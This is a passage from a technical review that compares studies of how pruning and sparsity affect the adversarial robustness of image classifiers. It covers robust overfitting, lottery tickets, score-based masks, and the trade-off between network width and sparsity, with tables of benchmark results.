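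The effect of pruning on robustness also depends on the task and the size of the dense network. On SVHN, a Wide ResNet at 90% sparsity had robust accuracy 2.7 points higher than its dense version. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, pruning a ResNet50 to 95% sparsity reduced its robust accuracy by about a third, from 32.0% to 21.4%. On CIFAR-10, a very wide network had more spare capacity and lost only 0.3 points when pruned to 90%.

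### Adversarial training leaves less room to prune

Sehwag and colleagues trained small VGG4 networks that were sparse from the start, to measure the effect of sparsity without inheriting weights from a large trained network. With 75% of its 460,000 weights missing, an adversarially trained VGG4 had 0.74 of the dense network's robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and 0.79 at 2/255. Naturally trained networks of the same sparsity had 0.92 of their dense counterpart's clean accuracy. In larger networks, robustness also fell faster than clean accuracy, but more slowly than in VGG4.

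The networks in this comparison were trained for different tasks. The VGG16 results make it possible to separate the effect of the training from the effect of the measure. The table shows how much of the dense network's accuracy remained after magnitude pruning to 99% sparsity.

| Training | Measure | Dense | 99% sparsity | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Clean accuracy | 95.1% | 86.1% | 0.91 |
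| Adversarial | Clean accuracy | 82.7% | 63.2% | 0.76 |
| Adversarial | Robust accuracy | 51.9% | 34.1% | 0.66 |

Pruning reduced clean accuracy much more after adversarial training than after natural training. Much of the faster decline therefore comes from adversarial training, which seems to leave the network with fewer weights it can do without. Robust accuracy fell even more than clean accuracy when adversarially trained networks were pruned. In the VGG16 trained from scratch at 99% sparsity, however, robust accuracy fell proportionally slightly less, to 47% of the dense network's value, compared with 42% for clean accuracy.

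Ye and colleagues plotted the weights of VGG16 and found fewer near zero after adversarial training than after natural training, which is consistent with this account. Magnitude pruning can therefore remove fewer weights without much harm to performance.

### Before and after retraining

Retraining accounts for most of the robustness in some of these pruned networks. In the appendix to *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye and colleagues removed filters from adversarially trained CIFAR-10 ResNets and tested the networks before and after retraining on attacked images. Without retraining, nearly all of them fell to 10% accuracy on both clean and attacked images, which is no better than guessing. The table compares the robust accuracy of the retrained networks with that of networks trained and pruned jointly, all cut down from w = 16.

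| Final width | Approximate sparsity | Pruned, then retrained | Joint training and pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75% | 46.40% | 48.00% |
| 4 | 94% | 46.17% | 47.19% |
| 2 | 98.4% | 42.14% | 42.86% |
| 1 | 99.6% | 36.18% | 37.99% |

The joint procedure adds 0.7 to 1.8 points, while retraining adds about 26 to 36 points. When Ye and colleagues only halved the width of a smaller network, ordinary retraining and the joint procedure gave nearly the same robust accuracy. For example, going from w = 2 to w = 1 gave 38.05% with ordinary retraining and 37.90% with the joint procedure.

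HYDRA depends much less on retraining. In a VGG16 at 99% sparsity, the learned mask alone gave 35.8% robust accuracy, and retraining raised it to 41.7%. The network that Sehwag and colleagues pruned by magnitude reached only 34.1%, even after retraining. HYDRA removes single weights instead of filters, which may explain part of the difference from the ResNet results. But its search for a mask is also a form of adversarial training, because it uses the loss on attacked images to choose which weights to keep.

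That search can even create robustness in a network that had none. Sehwag and colleagues learned a mask that removed half the weights of a naturally trained VGG16 and left the others unchanged. Robust accuracy rose from 0% to 43.5%, not far below the 51.9% of the adversarially trained network. The criterion for choosing weights can therefore matter a great deal. Sparsity alone can't explain the gain, because a mask chosen for clean accuracy has the same number of zeros.

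The type of training used after pruning also matters. Two results from Ye and colleagues and Sehwag and colleagues give indirect evidence of this, but neither group compared retraining the same pruned network on clean images with retraining it on attacked images.

- Sehwag and colleagues used clean images to learn a 50% mask for an adversarially trained VGG16. Its clean accuracy rose from 82.7% to 94.1%, close to the 95.0% of the naturally trained network with no robustness. They don't give its robust accuracy, but such a large shift suggests that much of the robustness was gone.
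- In the MNIST experiments of Ye and colleagues, natural training of the smallest network gave 98.25% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Networks of the same width that they pruned during adversarial training from w = 4 or more reached at least 87.79% robust accuracy.

These results agree with a review, *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), which cites findings that compression can preserve both accuracy and robustness if the method accounts for robustness, but that naive compression may reduce robustness.

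### Elaborate methods under one test

For their benchmark, Piras and colleagues re-tested ten methods that remove individual weights, at 90%, 95% and 99% sparsity, and four that remove filters, at 50%, 75% and 90%. They attacked every network with AutoAttack at 8/255 on the full test set. The benchmark includes Ye and colleagues' method under the name RADMM.

The table gives robust accuracy for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 after pruning individual weights. LAMP, the layer-by-layer sparsity rule mentioned in the first section, adds almost no computation. HARP learns scores, as HYDRA does, and also learns how much to cut from each layer. FlyingBird removes and restores weights during training. PwoA shrinks weights with ADMM and then trains the pruned network to imitate the dense one.

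| Method | Dense | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | Not reported | 39.69% | 37.57% | 30.04% |
| Magnitude pruning with LAMP | Not reported | 42.19% | 39.94% | 36.98% |
| RADMM | 44.42% | 43.68% | 42.56% | 37.21% |
| HYDRA | 46.92% | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% |
| PwoA | 49.48% | 45.35% | 41.25% | 28.95% |
| HARP | 49.48% | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |
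| FlyingBird | Not reported | 46.49% | 46.10% | 42.02% |

The best elaborate method beats magnitude pruning with LAMP by about four points at 90% sparsity and by more than eight at 99%. However, magnitude pruning with LAMP had higher robust accuracy than the elaborate methods in 23 of 60 comparisons across ResNet18 and VGG16. It still did better in 12 of the 48 comparisons that remain after excluding two methods whose published results Piras and colleagues had trouble reproducing. They found that few papers had compared their methods with simple magnitude pruning.

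HARP leads partly because its dense ResNet18 was five points more robust than RADMM's. At 90% sparsity, RADMM kept 98% of its dense network's robust accuracy, while HARP and HYDRA each kept 92%. At 99%, HARP kept 92%, compared with 84% for RADMM and 83% for HYDRA. HARP therefore does have an advantage at extreme sparsity, but its advantage at 90% is smaller than it looks in the table.

PwoA gives a better comparison because it started from the same dense networks as HARP. The two were almost equal at 90% sparsity, but at 99% HARP was more than 16 points ahead. The number of remaining weights and the robustness of the dense network can't explain that gap. Piras and colleagues suspect that the benefit comes from choosing each layer's sparsity, which PwoA doesn't do. But the two methods also retrain differently, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of layer sparsity. The improvement from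 adding LAMP to magnitude pruning is more direct evidence that choosing each layer's sparsity helps.

In the benchmark, robust accuracy also rose and then fell as HARP pruned ResNet18 on SVHN, from 42.08% for the dense network to 45.95% at 95% sparsity and 34.42% at 99%. VGG16 stayed within one percentage point of its dense accuracy throughout. Piras and colleagues treat SVHN as a secondary check because they had to adapt several methods to it and some failed to train.

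### Making the choice of weights more stable

Score-based methods have a weakness at the cut-off between kept and removed weights. If two weights near it have scores of 0.500 and 0.501, a tiny change can reverse which one survives. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, try to find scores for which such changes do little harm. They minimise the adversarial loss at the worst nearby scores:

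min over s of max over z of L(w ⊙ M(s + z, k)), with ‖z‖ ≤ γ‖s‖ in each layer

Here w stands for the fixed weights, M for the mask that keeps the k highest scores, and z for a small change to the scores. L is the loss on attacked images, and γ limits the size of z. At each update, S2AP moves the scores in a direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, uses it to update the scores, and then removes the temporary change. S2AP can be added to HYDRA, HARP and other methods that learn scores.

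The gains from S2AP are small. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, it raised HARP's robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.7 to 1.2 points at sparsities from 80% to 99%, and HYDRA's by 0.5 to 1.3. HYDRA's results varied between runs by about as much, with standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.4 points, so its individual gains are uncertain. S2AP also applies a similar temporary change to the surviving weights during retraining, so some of the improvement may come from retraining and not from a better mask.

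Differences between experiments can be larger than these gains. For HARP without S2AP on the same architecture, images and attack, robust accuracy fell from 49.47% at 90% sparsity to 42.24% at 99% in the S2AP experiments, but barely changed in the earlier benchmark (45.40% and 45.50%).

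## Sparse networks trained adversarially from the start: less robust overfitting

A network can be sparse throughout adversarial training, instead of being pruned afterward as in HYDRA and similar methods. This tends to reduce robust overfitting, the loss of robust accuracy on test images late in training. By the end of training, sparse networks often have robust accuracy several points higher than dense ones, but nearly all of this advantage disappears if one uses the dense network's best checkpoint instead of its last.

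### Robust overfitting in a dense ResNet-18

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Sparsity Winning Twice*, trained a dense ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 images attacked with ten steps of PGD at 8/255, and tested it with 20 steps. They set aside a tenth of the training images for validation. For each network, they reported both the version with the highest robust accuracy on the validation images (the best version) and the version after the last epoch (the final version).

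The best version classified 51.10% of the 10,000 attacked test images correctly, but the final version only 43.61%. Clean accuracy rose from 81.15% to 83.38% over the same period, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the decline. The final version's robust accuracy was 38.82 points higher on training images than on test images, which implies about 82% on training images. Much of the robustness the network learned therefore applied only to its training images.

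### Robust Bird and Flying Bird

Chen and colleagues expected a network with fewer weights to overfit less. They tested two ways of making it sparse. Robust Bird finds a fixed mask early in training:

1. Train the dense network on clean images. After each epoch, record which weights magnitude pruning would remove at the target sparsity.
2. Stop when the masks from several consecutive epochs are nearly the same.
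3. Apply the latest mask and reset the surviving weights to their starting values.
4. Train the resulting sparse network on attacked images.

Robust Bird can choose its mask without adversarial attacks. On CIFAR-100 at 90% sparsity, masks from clean training gave a robust accuracy of 25.83%, versus 25.34% for masks from adversarial training. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to depend on identifying weights that help an attacker. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) describes later work that found that robust patterns of connections also emerge early in adversarial training, well before the weights settle.

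Flying Bird starts adversarial training with a random mask and updates it every 2,000 steps by removing the smallest weights and restoring the same number elsewhere. It restores the weights with the largest gradients, where a change should reduce the loss fastest, and starts them at zero. The share of weights it replaces begins at 50% and shrinks as training goes on.

A variant, Flying Bird+, also adjusts the sparsity. It prunes slightly more when the gap between training and validation accuracy keeps widening, and regrows slightly more when the validation loss stops changing. Its stated sparsity is therefore only the starting value. The ResNet-18 that started at 80% sparsity ended up using less computation per image than a Flying Bird network at 90%, so its final sparsity was probably much higher than 80%.

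The table gives robust accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images.

| Network | Sparsity | Best | Final | Loss from best to final | Train-test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0% | 51.10% | 43.61% | 7.49 | 38.82 |
| Robust Bird | 80% | 50.18% | 46.10% | 4.08 | 23.37 |
| Robust Bird | 90% | 49.09% | 46.56% | 2.53 | 16.62 |
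| Robust Bird | 95% | 47.53% | 46.48% | 1.05 | 9.20 |
| Flying Bird | 80% | 51.62% | 46.37% | 5.25 | 28.90 |
| Flying Bird | 90% | 50.97% | 48.10% | 2.87 | 20.07 |
| Flying Bird | 95% | 49.62% | 48.46% | 1.16 | 13.32 |
| Flying Bird+ | 80% | 51.70% | 47.51% | 4.19 | 23.89 |
| Flying Bird+ | 90% | 50.88% | 49.27% | 1.61 | 15.16 |
| Flying Bird+ | 95% | 49.37% | 48.84% | 0.53 | 9.27 |

The train-test gap can make the benefit look larger than it is, because the gap also narrows when training accuracy falls. With Flying Bird+ at 90% sparsity, the gap is 23.66 points narrower than in the dense network. Only 5.66 of those points come from better accuracy on test images. The other 18 come from worse accuracy on training images, which falls from about 82% to 64%.

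A small dense network with about as many weights as the 90% sparse ones had a gap of only 13.86 points, but its best robust accuracy was 46.81%. Fewer weights therefore reduce overfitting, while their arrangement affects how robust the network remains.

The share of weights removed from each layer seems to matter more than which ones are removed. Chen and colleagues also tested a method that sets each layer's sparsity by a formula and then prunes at random within the layer. At 90% sparsity, its best and final robust accuracies were 49.74% and 48.05%, both higher than Robust Bird's. Random pruning without the formula reached only 47.09% and 44.97%. In the benchmark by Piras and colleagues, magnitude pruning also did better with a layer-by-layer rule.

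### When sparsity does not reduce overfitting

Light pruning had little effect on robust overfitting. At 40% sparsity, the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with Flying Bird+ fell 7.80 points between its best and final checkpoints, slightly more than that of the dense network. In VGG16, Robust Bird at 80% sparsity increased the drop from 5.60 to 6.03 points on CIFAR-10 and from 4.70 to 5.98 on CIFAR-100.

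Pruning also did little to reduce robust overfitting in WideResNet-34-10, a much larger network. The dense version lost 7.90 points on CIFAR-10, while the two Flying Bird versions both lost about 8.5 at 80% sparsity, and 8.11 and 7.33 at 90%. The network has about 46 million weights, so 80% sparsity leaves roughly nine million, close to the 11 million or so in a dense ResNet-18, which overfits badly. The number of weights left may therefore matter more than the share removed.

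### Stopping the dense network early

Early stopping, like pruning, can avoid robust overfitting. It means saving the network during training and keeping the version that does best on validation images. Chen and colleagues report the best version of each network, which shows what that network would achieve with early stopping.

The table shows the robust accuracy of Flying Bird+ at a starting sparsity of 80% minus that of the dense network, in percentage points.

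| Network and images | Attack | Difference between final versions | Difference between best versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD | +3.90 | +0.60 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | PGD | +3.75 | −0.27 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | PGD | +3.35 | −0.48 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | PGD | +2.51 | −0.08 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | PGD | +0.96 | +0.16 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | PGD | −0.01 | +0.61 |
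| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | +2.50 | −0.35 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | +2.63 | −0.26 |

Across the six PGD comparisons, the sparse network's average advantage falls from 2.4 points to 0.1 when training stops early for both networks. Under AutoAttack, the dense network is slightly ahead. When the best versions are compared under PGD, the sparse network's largest advantage in the paper is 0.85 points, for a VGG16 on CIFAR-100 at 60% sparsity. This is small enough to be chance, especially as it is the largest of dozens of comparisons and the paper doesn't report the spread between training runs.

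For every architecture and dataset in the paper, the best version of the dense network was also more robust under PGD than the final version of every sparse network. Sparsity therefore prevents some of the robustness loss from overfitting, but early stopping prevents more. Sparsity is instead useful because it saves weights with little loss of robustness. At a starting sparsity of 90%, the best Flying Bird+ ResNet-18 was only 0.22 points less robust than the best dense one.

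Not every regulariser works as well as early stopping. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and simple data augmentation don't prevent robust overfitting. Their own dense networks overfitted despite weight decay. Sparsity therefore has an effect on robust overfitting that these methods don't.

Chen and colleagues also combined Flying Bird+ with two methods that reduce robust overfitting: knowledge distillation, which trains a network to imitate another network's outputs, and stochastic weight averaging, which averages weights from several points in training. They report that adding Flying Bird+ improved robust accuracy further. This is the paper's best evidence that sparsity has a benefit beyond that of other regularisation, but it comes from one architecture on one image dataset.

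"Sparsity Winning Twice" suggests that sparse networks generalise better because they settle in flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely affect it. The paper's plots show flatter regions around the Flying Bird networks than around the dense one, but they don't show whether flatness causes the reduction in overfitting or only accompanies it.

More training data can also limit overfitting, so sparsity should help less when there is more data. Sehwag and colleagues trained a VGG16 with extra images, and it became less robust when pruned. But they pruned it after training, so the result doesn't show how extra data would affect a network that is sparse from the start.

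### Winning tickets for adversarial training

*The Search for Sparse, Robust Neural Networks* (2019), an early study, challenged the intuition that a network cannot be both sparse and robust. It reports that applying the lottery ticket procedure with adversarial training produced networks that were both.

Gilles (2020), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis in an Adversarial Setting*, found that sparse networks up to 96% smaller than the dense originals could be at least as accurate. He used PGD to adversarially train a ResNet-20 and a version with layers eight times as wide. After a full training run, he removed the smallest weights across all layers, returned the remaining weights to their values from early in training, and trained them again.

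Gilles compared his masks with random ones because almost any mask works at low sparsity. With 90% of the weights left, even random pruning can produce a matching network. He also suggests that Ye and colleagues missed matching networks because they reset the weights to their initial values. This can't be the whole explanation, since *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* also used the initial values and found a matching VGG16.

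Gilles found that the smallest matching networks were about the same size with and without adversarial training, while Sehwag and colleagues found that sparsity does more harm in adversarially trained networks. Gilles measured the sparsity at which accuracy begins to fall, whereas Sehwag and colleagues measured how far it had fallen at a given sparsity. Both findings could hold if adversarially trained networks begin to lose accuracy at about the same sparsity as other networks but then lose it faster.

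### Robust subnetworks without trained weights

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, found robust networks without training any weights. They gave the weights random values and searched for a mask that minimised the loss on images attacked with seven-step PGD. HYDRA learns its mask in a similar way, but normally starts from adversarially trained weights. In most of Fu and colleagues' experiments, the weights in a layer differed only in sign, so magnitude pruning could not have chosen between them.

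Networks with 60% to 95% sparsity had robust accuracy comparable to that of the adversarially trained dense network when tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 20-step PGD at 8/255. At 80% sparsity, for example, a ResNet18 had 2.08 points lower robust accuracy and 2.43 points lower clean accuracy than its dense counterpart.

Robustness fell when networks kept either a very large or a very small share of their random weights. A network that keeps more than 60% of them is still close to the original random network, whose predictions are little better than chance. Fu and colleagues say that networks with very few weights, such as 5%, have too few parameters. There are also fewer possible masks at both extremes. With ten weights, for example, there are 252 ways to keep five, but only ten ways to keep one and ten ways to keep nine.

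Reduced overfitting cannot explain the rise in this experiment, because the unpruned network has learned nothing. Choosing the mask is a form of training. Training the remaining weights as well usually helped, but the change in robust accuracy was between −0.22 and 3.52 points at sparsities from 80% to 99%. Masks found in adversarially trained networks always gave the highest robust accuracy, so training the dense network first still helped somewhat.

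Some of the larger gains that Fu and colleagues report come from comparing different architectures. On ImageNet, a ResNet101 at 75% sparsity had about as many weights as a dense ResNet18 and was 3.56 points more robust at a perturbation budget of 2/255, but a ResNet50 at 60% sparsity was 1.85 points less robust than the ResNet18. In another comparison, a WideResNet32 at 95% sparsity scored 2.51 points higher than a dense ResNet18 under AutoAttack. These results show that a large random network can contain a good small one, but not that pruning makes a given network more robust.

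Fu and colleagues also found signs of another kind of overfitting, to the type of attack used in training. They used l∞ attacks both to train dense networks and to search for masks, then tested the resulting networks with l2 attacks. At an l2 budget of 2.00, the dense WideResNet32 kept 34.66% accuracy and the 95% sparse version kept 45.96%. However, the l2 attack may have been weak. On a CIFAR image, this budget allows every change that an l∞ budget of 8/255 allows, and many larger ones, so a strong attack would probably have reduced both networks' accuracy further.

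### Overfitting and the decline at high sparsity

Reduced overfitting could plausibly explain a sparse network's gain in robustness when researchers compare it with a dense network at the end of a long adversarial training run. It may explain the gain of nearly three points that *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* reports for a pruned ResNet18 on Tiny-ImageNet. Overfitting could easily produce a gain of that size, since the dense ResNet-18 of Chen and colleagues lost about five points of robust accuracy on the same dataset, falling from 20.84% at its best to 15.76% at the end. If a gain remains when both networks stop at their best points, it probably has another cause.

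The decline in robust accuracy at high sparsity cannot be due to overfitting, because overfitting shrinks as sparsity rises. As sparsity rose from 80% to 95%, the gap between Flying Bird's best and final robust accuracy shrank from 5.25 points to 1.16, but its best robust accuracy also fell, from 51.62% to 49.62%. Even on training images, robust accuracy fell from about 75% to 62%. In the benchmark by Piras and colleagues, Flying Bird's robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell by a further four points between 95% and 99% sparsity.

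The threshold sparsity therefore depends on when training stops. At 95% sparsity, Flying Bird+ was 5.23 points more robust than the dense network when both were trained to the end, but 1.73 points less robust when each was stopped at its best checkpoint.

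## Sparsity varied while the number of weights stays fixed

Having too few weights might cause the fall in robustness at high sparsity, if overfitting doesn't. Ordinary pruning can't test this cleanly, because it raises the share of zeros and lowers the number of remaining weights at the same time. In *Understanding the effect of sparsity on neural networks robustness*, Timpl, Entezari and colleagues (2021) kept the number of nonzero weights fixed by making networks wider or deeper as they became sparser. Robustness first rose with sparsity and then fell at extreme levels. They conclude that the rapid drop seen in compressed networks comes from lost capacity rather than from sparsity. However, the changes in width can affect robustness too.

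### Adding zeros without losing weights

A dense layer that connects 100 neurons to 100 others has 10,000 weights. Pruning it to 75% sparsity leaves 2,500. A 200-by-200 layer has 40,000 weights, so at 75% sparsity it has 10,000, as many as the smaller dense layer.

| Layer | Sparsity | Weights kept | Average inputs per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 by 100 | 0% | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 by 100 | 75% | 2,500 | 25 |
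| 200 by 200 | 75% | 10,000 | 50 |
| 400 by 400 | 93.75% | 10,000 | 25 |

The method comes from *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari, 2020), which used it to study clean accuracy. A random mask removes weights from each layer in proportion to the layer's size and stays the same throughout training. Because the mask is random, no gain can come from a clever choice of weights. Timpl and colleagues also made networks deeper by duplicating layers before masking them. For example, four 100 by 100 layers at 75% sparsity have 10,000 weights in total, the same as one dense layer of that size.

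The experiments used fully connected networks (MLPs), VGGs and ResNets trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the widening experiments, the dense MLP had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and the widest sparse version had 32,768. The dense VGG11 and ResNet18 had 16 channels in their first layer, a quarter of the usual number. In the deepening experiments, the MLPs had up to eight layers, VGG grew from 11 to 16 layers, and ResNet grew from 18 to 50.

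Timpl and colleagues also sparsified networks after training by removing the smallest weights, without retraining. This is a weaker control because the larger networks have more weights during training and match the smaller ones in number only after pruning.

### Attacks, corrupted images and noisy weights

The adversarial tests used a single-step FGSM-type attack and three iterative attacks: PGD, the basic iterative method (a repeated FGSM), and APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD. Under all four, accuracy rose as the networks became wider and sparser, then fell at the extreme sparsities where clean accuracy also fell. The attacks did the most damage to the dense VGG networks trained on MNIST, and sparsity reduced that damage.

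The size of these gains is hard to judge, because Timpl and colleagues give the adversarial results only as curves and don't state the perturbation budget. They describe no adversarial training, so they probably didn't use it, and networks trained without it usually have almost no robustness at ordinary budgets. The adversarial results also cover only widening with masks set before training. The evidence for deeper networks and for pruning after training comes from the other tests.

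In one of these, they added random noise to each weight in proportion to its size, and in the other they altered the images with blur, contrast changes and similar corruptions. Accuracy again rose with sparsity and then fell. They take the greater tolerance of noisy weights as a sign of flatter regions of the loss. "Sparsity Winning Twice" also uses flatness to explain reduced overfitting. Pruning after training improved VGG slightly, but accuracy fell at a lower sparsity than with masks set before training.

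Robustness and clean accuracy fell together, which gives some support to the capacity explanation. In several experiments with ordinary pruning, including those of Merkle and colleagues, robustness fell well before clean accuracy did. This may be because robust classification needs more weights than ordinary classification, so a shrinking network becomes too small for it first. If so, keeping the number of weights fixed would prevent the early loss. But the networks, attacks and training also differed between these studies. Timpl and colleagues relied on earlier work for evidence of the rapid drop in robustness and didn't prune their own networks at a fixed width for comparison.

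### Sparsity and width change together

For most layers, the number of weights left is roughly proportional to width² × (1 − sparsity), so a sparser network must be wider to keep the same number of weights. A network might lose three points of robust accuracy from sparsity and gain four from width, and the experiment would show only the net gain of one point.

Golubeva and colleagues attribute most of the benefit in their experiments to width. They trained dense and sparse versions of ResNet-18 on ImageNet at several widths. All the sparse versions had 11.7 million weights, the same number as the narrowest dense network.

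| Width | Weights when dense | Clean accuracy when dense | Sparsity with 11.7 million weights | Clean accuracy when sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.7 million | 68.03% | – | – |
| 90 | 22.8 million | 69.11% | 49% | 69.56% |
| 128 | 45.7 million | 70.22% | 74% | 70.02% |
| 181 | 90.7 million | 70.91% | 87% | 70.66% |
| 256 | 180.6 million | 71.89% | 94% | 70.53% |

Increasing the width from 64 to 181 raised accuracy by 2.6 points without adding any weights. At a width of 181, removing 87% of the weights lowered accuracy by only a quarter of a point. At 256, the sparse network was slightly less accurate than the one at 181 and 1.4 points less accurate than the dense network of the same width. Golubeva and colleagues found that test accuracy started to fall at about the same width as training accuracy, and concluded that very high sparsity makes networks harder to train.

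These figures are for clean accuracy, and robust accuracy could behave differently. A similar grid of adversarially trained networks would show how much robustness comes from width and how much from the number of weights. Timpl and colleagues tested only the equivalent of the sparse column and its dense starting point. Their results show that a sparse, wide network can be at least as robust as a dense, narrow one with the same number of weights, but not that sparsity does no harm.

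### How width affects adversarially trained networks

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, studied width in dense networks. They separated robust accuracy into two conditions, that the network classifies an image correctly and that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's answer. Perturbation stability is the share of images that meet the second condition, whether or not the answer is correct.

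The networks were WideResNet-34s trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty, weighted by λ, for changes in the network's output under attack. The table shows results under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| λ | Width factor | Clean accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 6 | 5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
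| 6 | 10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 18 | 1 | 70.13% | 74.63% | 47.02% |
| 18 | 5 | 79.97% | 73.77% | 55.43% |
| 18 | 10 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

At λ = 6, the widest network had 6.4 points higher robust accuracy than the narrowest because it classified more images correctly before any attack, even though its predictions were slightly easier to change. Increasing the width from 5 to 10 lowered robust accuracy slightly at λ = 6 but raised it by a point at λ = 18. The effect of width therefore depends on the training settings, and using the same settings for every width can understate how robust wide networks can be.

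The gain in the experiments of Timpl and colleagues could also come mainly from better clean accuracy. If widening raises clean accuracy from 60% to 66%, and half of the correctly classified images are still classified correctly under attack in both cases, robust accuracy rises from 30% to 33% although the network is no better at resisting perturbations. They don't report perturbation stability, which would help to distinguish better resistance from better clean accuracy.

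Wu and colleagues attribute the lower stability of wide networks to a larger local Lipschitz constant. They derive an upper bound on this constant that grows with the square root of width, assuming very wide dense networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. Their estimates of the constant during adversarial training also tended to be higher for wider networks.

Widening a layer raises its l2 operator norm, but a sparse mask can reverse this effect. For a dense n-by-n layer of independent random weights with standard deviation σ, the norm is about 2σ√n. Widening the layer from 100 by 100 to 200 by 200 raises the norm from 20σ to 28σ. If a random mask then removes 75% of the weights, the norm falls to about 14σ, below that of the original layer. This assumes σ stays the same, but initialization and training can both change it. Still, the calculation shows why findings about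 wide dense networks may not apply to wide sparse ones.

Theoretical results on width also disagree. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, derive a bound on how much random perturbations change a network's output on average. With one common way of choosing the starting weights, the bound is proportional to:

√(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d)

Here m is the width, L the number of layers, d the number of inputs and o the number of outputs. As width increases, the first term rises and then shrinks towards zero, so the bound gets worse before it improves and levels off. Ignoring constants that the formula omits, the peak is at m = L³/2, or a width of 500 for a ten-layer network. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they therefore find that extra width helps once a network is wide enough. But the bound is for dense networks and random perturbations, which are much less damaging than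 the ones an attacker looks for.

### Loose connections between layers

Timpl and colleagues attribute the remaining fall at very high sparsity to poor connectivity between layers, which makes training harder. VGG networks had trouble converging when only about 10% of their weights remained. ResNets had less trouble, perhaps because their skip connections carry signals past the masked layers. Making networks deeper caused more problems than making them wider, since a signal has to pass through every additional sparse layer.

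Poor connectivity can also undermine the experiment's main control, because a weight has no effect if nothing connects its neuron to the output. This problem can be serious in the one-hidden-layer MLP for MNIST, which has 784 inputs and ten outputs, so each dense hidden neuron has only ten outgoing weights. The table assumes that the random mask keeps the same share of weights in both layers.

| Hidden neurons | Sparsity | Weights kept | Hidden neurons with no outgoing weight |
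|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0% | 101,632 | 0% |
| 256 | 50% | 101,632 | 0.1% |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 101,632 | 26% |
| 4,096 | 96.9% | 101,632 | 73% |
| 32,768 | 99.6% | 101,632 | 96% |

In the widest network, only about 5,000 of the 101,632 remaining weights would lie on a path from an input to an output, so a fall in robustness at this width could still come from having too few usable weights. Keeping more of the output layer avoids much of this problem. In a smaller MLP with 3,970 weights, Golubeva and colleagues got the best accuracy when they kept over 80% of the last layer and only 3% to 6% of the weights overall.

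*Connectivity Matters* (Vysogorets and Kempe, 2021) defines effective sparsity as the share of weights that cannot affect the output, either because they were pruned or because pruning disconnected them. Randomly removing 99% of the weights in LeNet-300-100 gave a compression ratio of 100x by the usual count, but about 1,000x when the disconnected weights were also counted as removed. With SynFlow, a method that repeatedly removes the weights on the weakest paths through the network, both ratios were 100x. The difference between the two ratios is often negligible at moderate compression, so it casts less doubt on the rise in robustness there than on the fall at higher compression.

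*Correlation Analysis between the Robustness of Sparse Neural Networks* (2021) offers some further evidence that the pattern of connections matters. It turned random graphs into sparse networks and found that adversarial robustness correlated with average path length, as well as with the density of connections and the number of weights. However, graphs that differ in one property may also differ in the others.

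### The number of weights is a rough measure of capacity

Even dense networks with the same number of weights can differ in robustness. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, adversarially trained 125 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, varying the depth of each of the three stages. Networks with about 20 million weights differed by around six percentage points in accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, and some were more robust than networks with over 80 million weights.

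The position of the weights seems to explain part of the difference. The five most robust networks all had a shallow last stage. Narrowing the last stage also helped, up to a point, but narrowing either of the first two usually reduced robustness. Fixing the number of weights therefore doesn't guarantee a fixed capacity for robust classification, especially if a mask or a change of architecture moves weights between layers. *GRAPE* (2026) likewise argues that the total number of parameters is not enough to explain robustness, and proposes starting with a small network and adding capacity during adversarial training.

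Experiments in which the number of weights falls also suggest that this number matters. In *Robust Sparse Regularization* (2019), a network at a quarter of its usual width could reach only 38.33% sparsity before it lost accuracy on clean or attacked images, while wider networks could be made sparser. Sehwag and colleagues found a similar pattern with their small VGG4 networks.

Large networks can gain robustness from sparsity without being widened. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Pruning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with fixed random masks. They kept width and depth the same, so the number of weights fell as sparsity rose. Mild sparsity significantly improved the adversarial robustness of large networks such as ResNet-56 and ResNet-110. Liu and colleagues suggest that the dense versions overfit and that random pruning acts as regularisation. Because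 the width was fixed and the masks were random, neither extra width nor a careful choice of which weights to keep can explain the gain.

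## How many parameters robust learning needs

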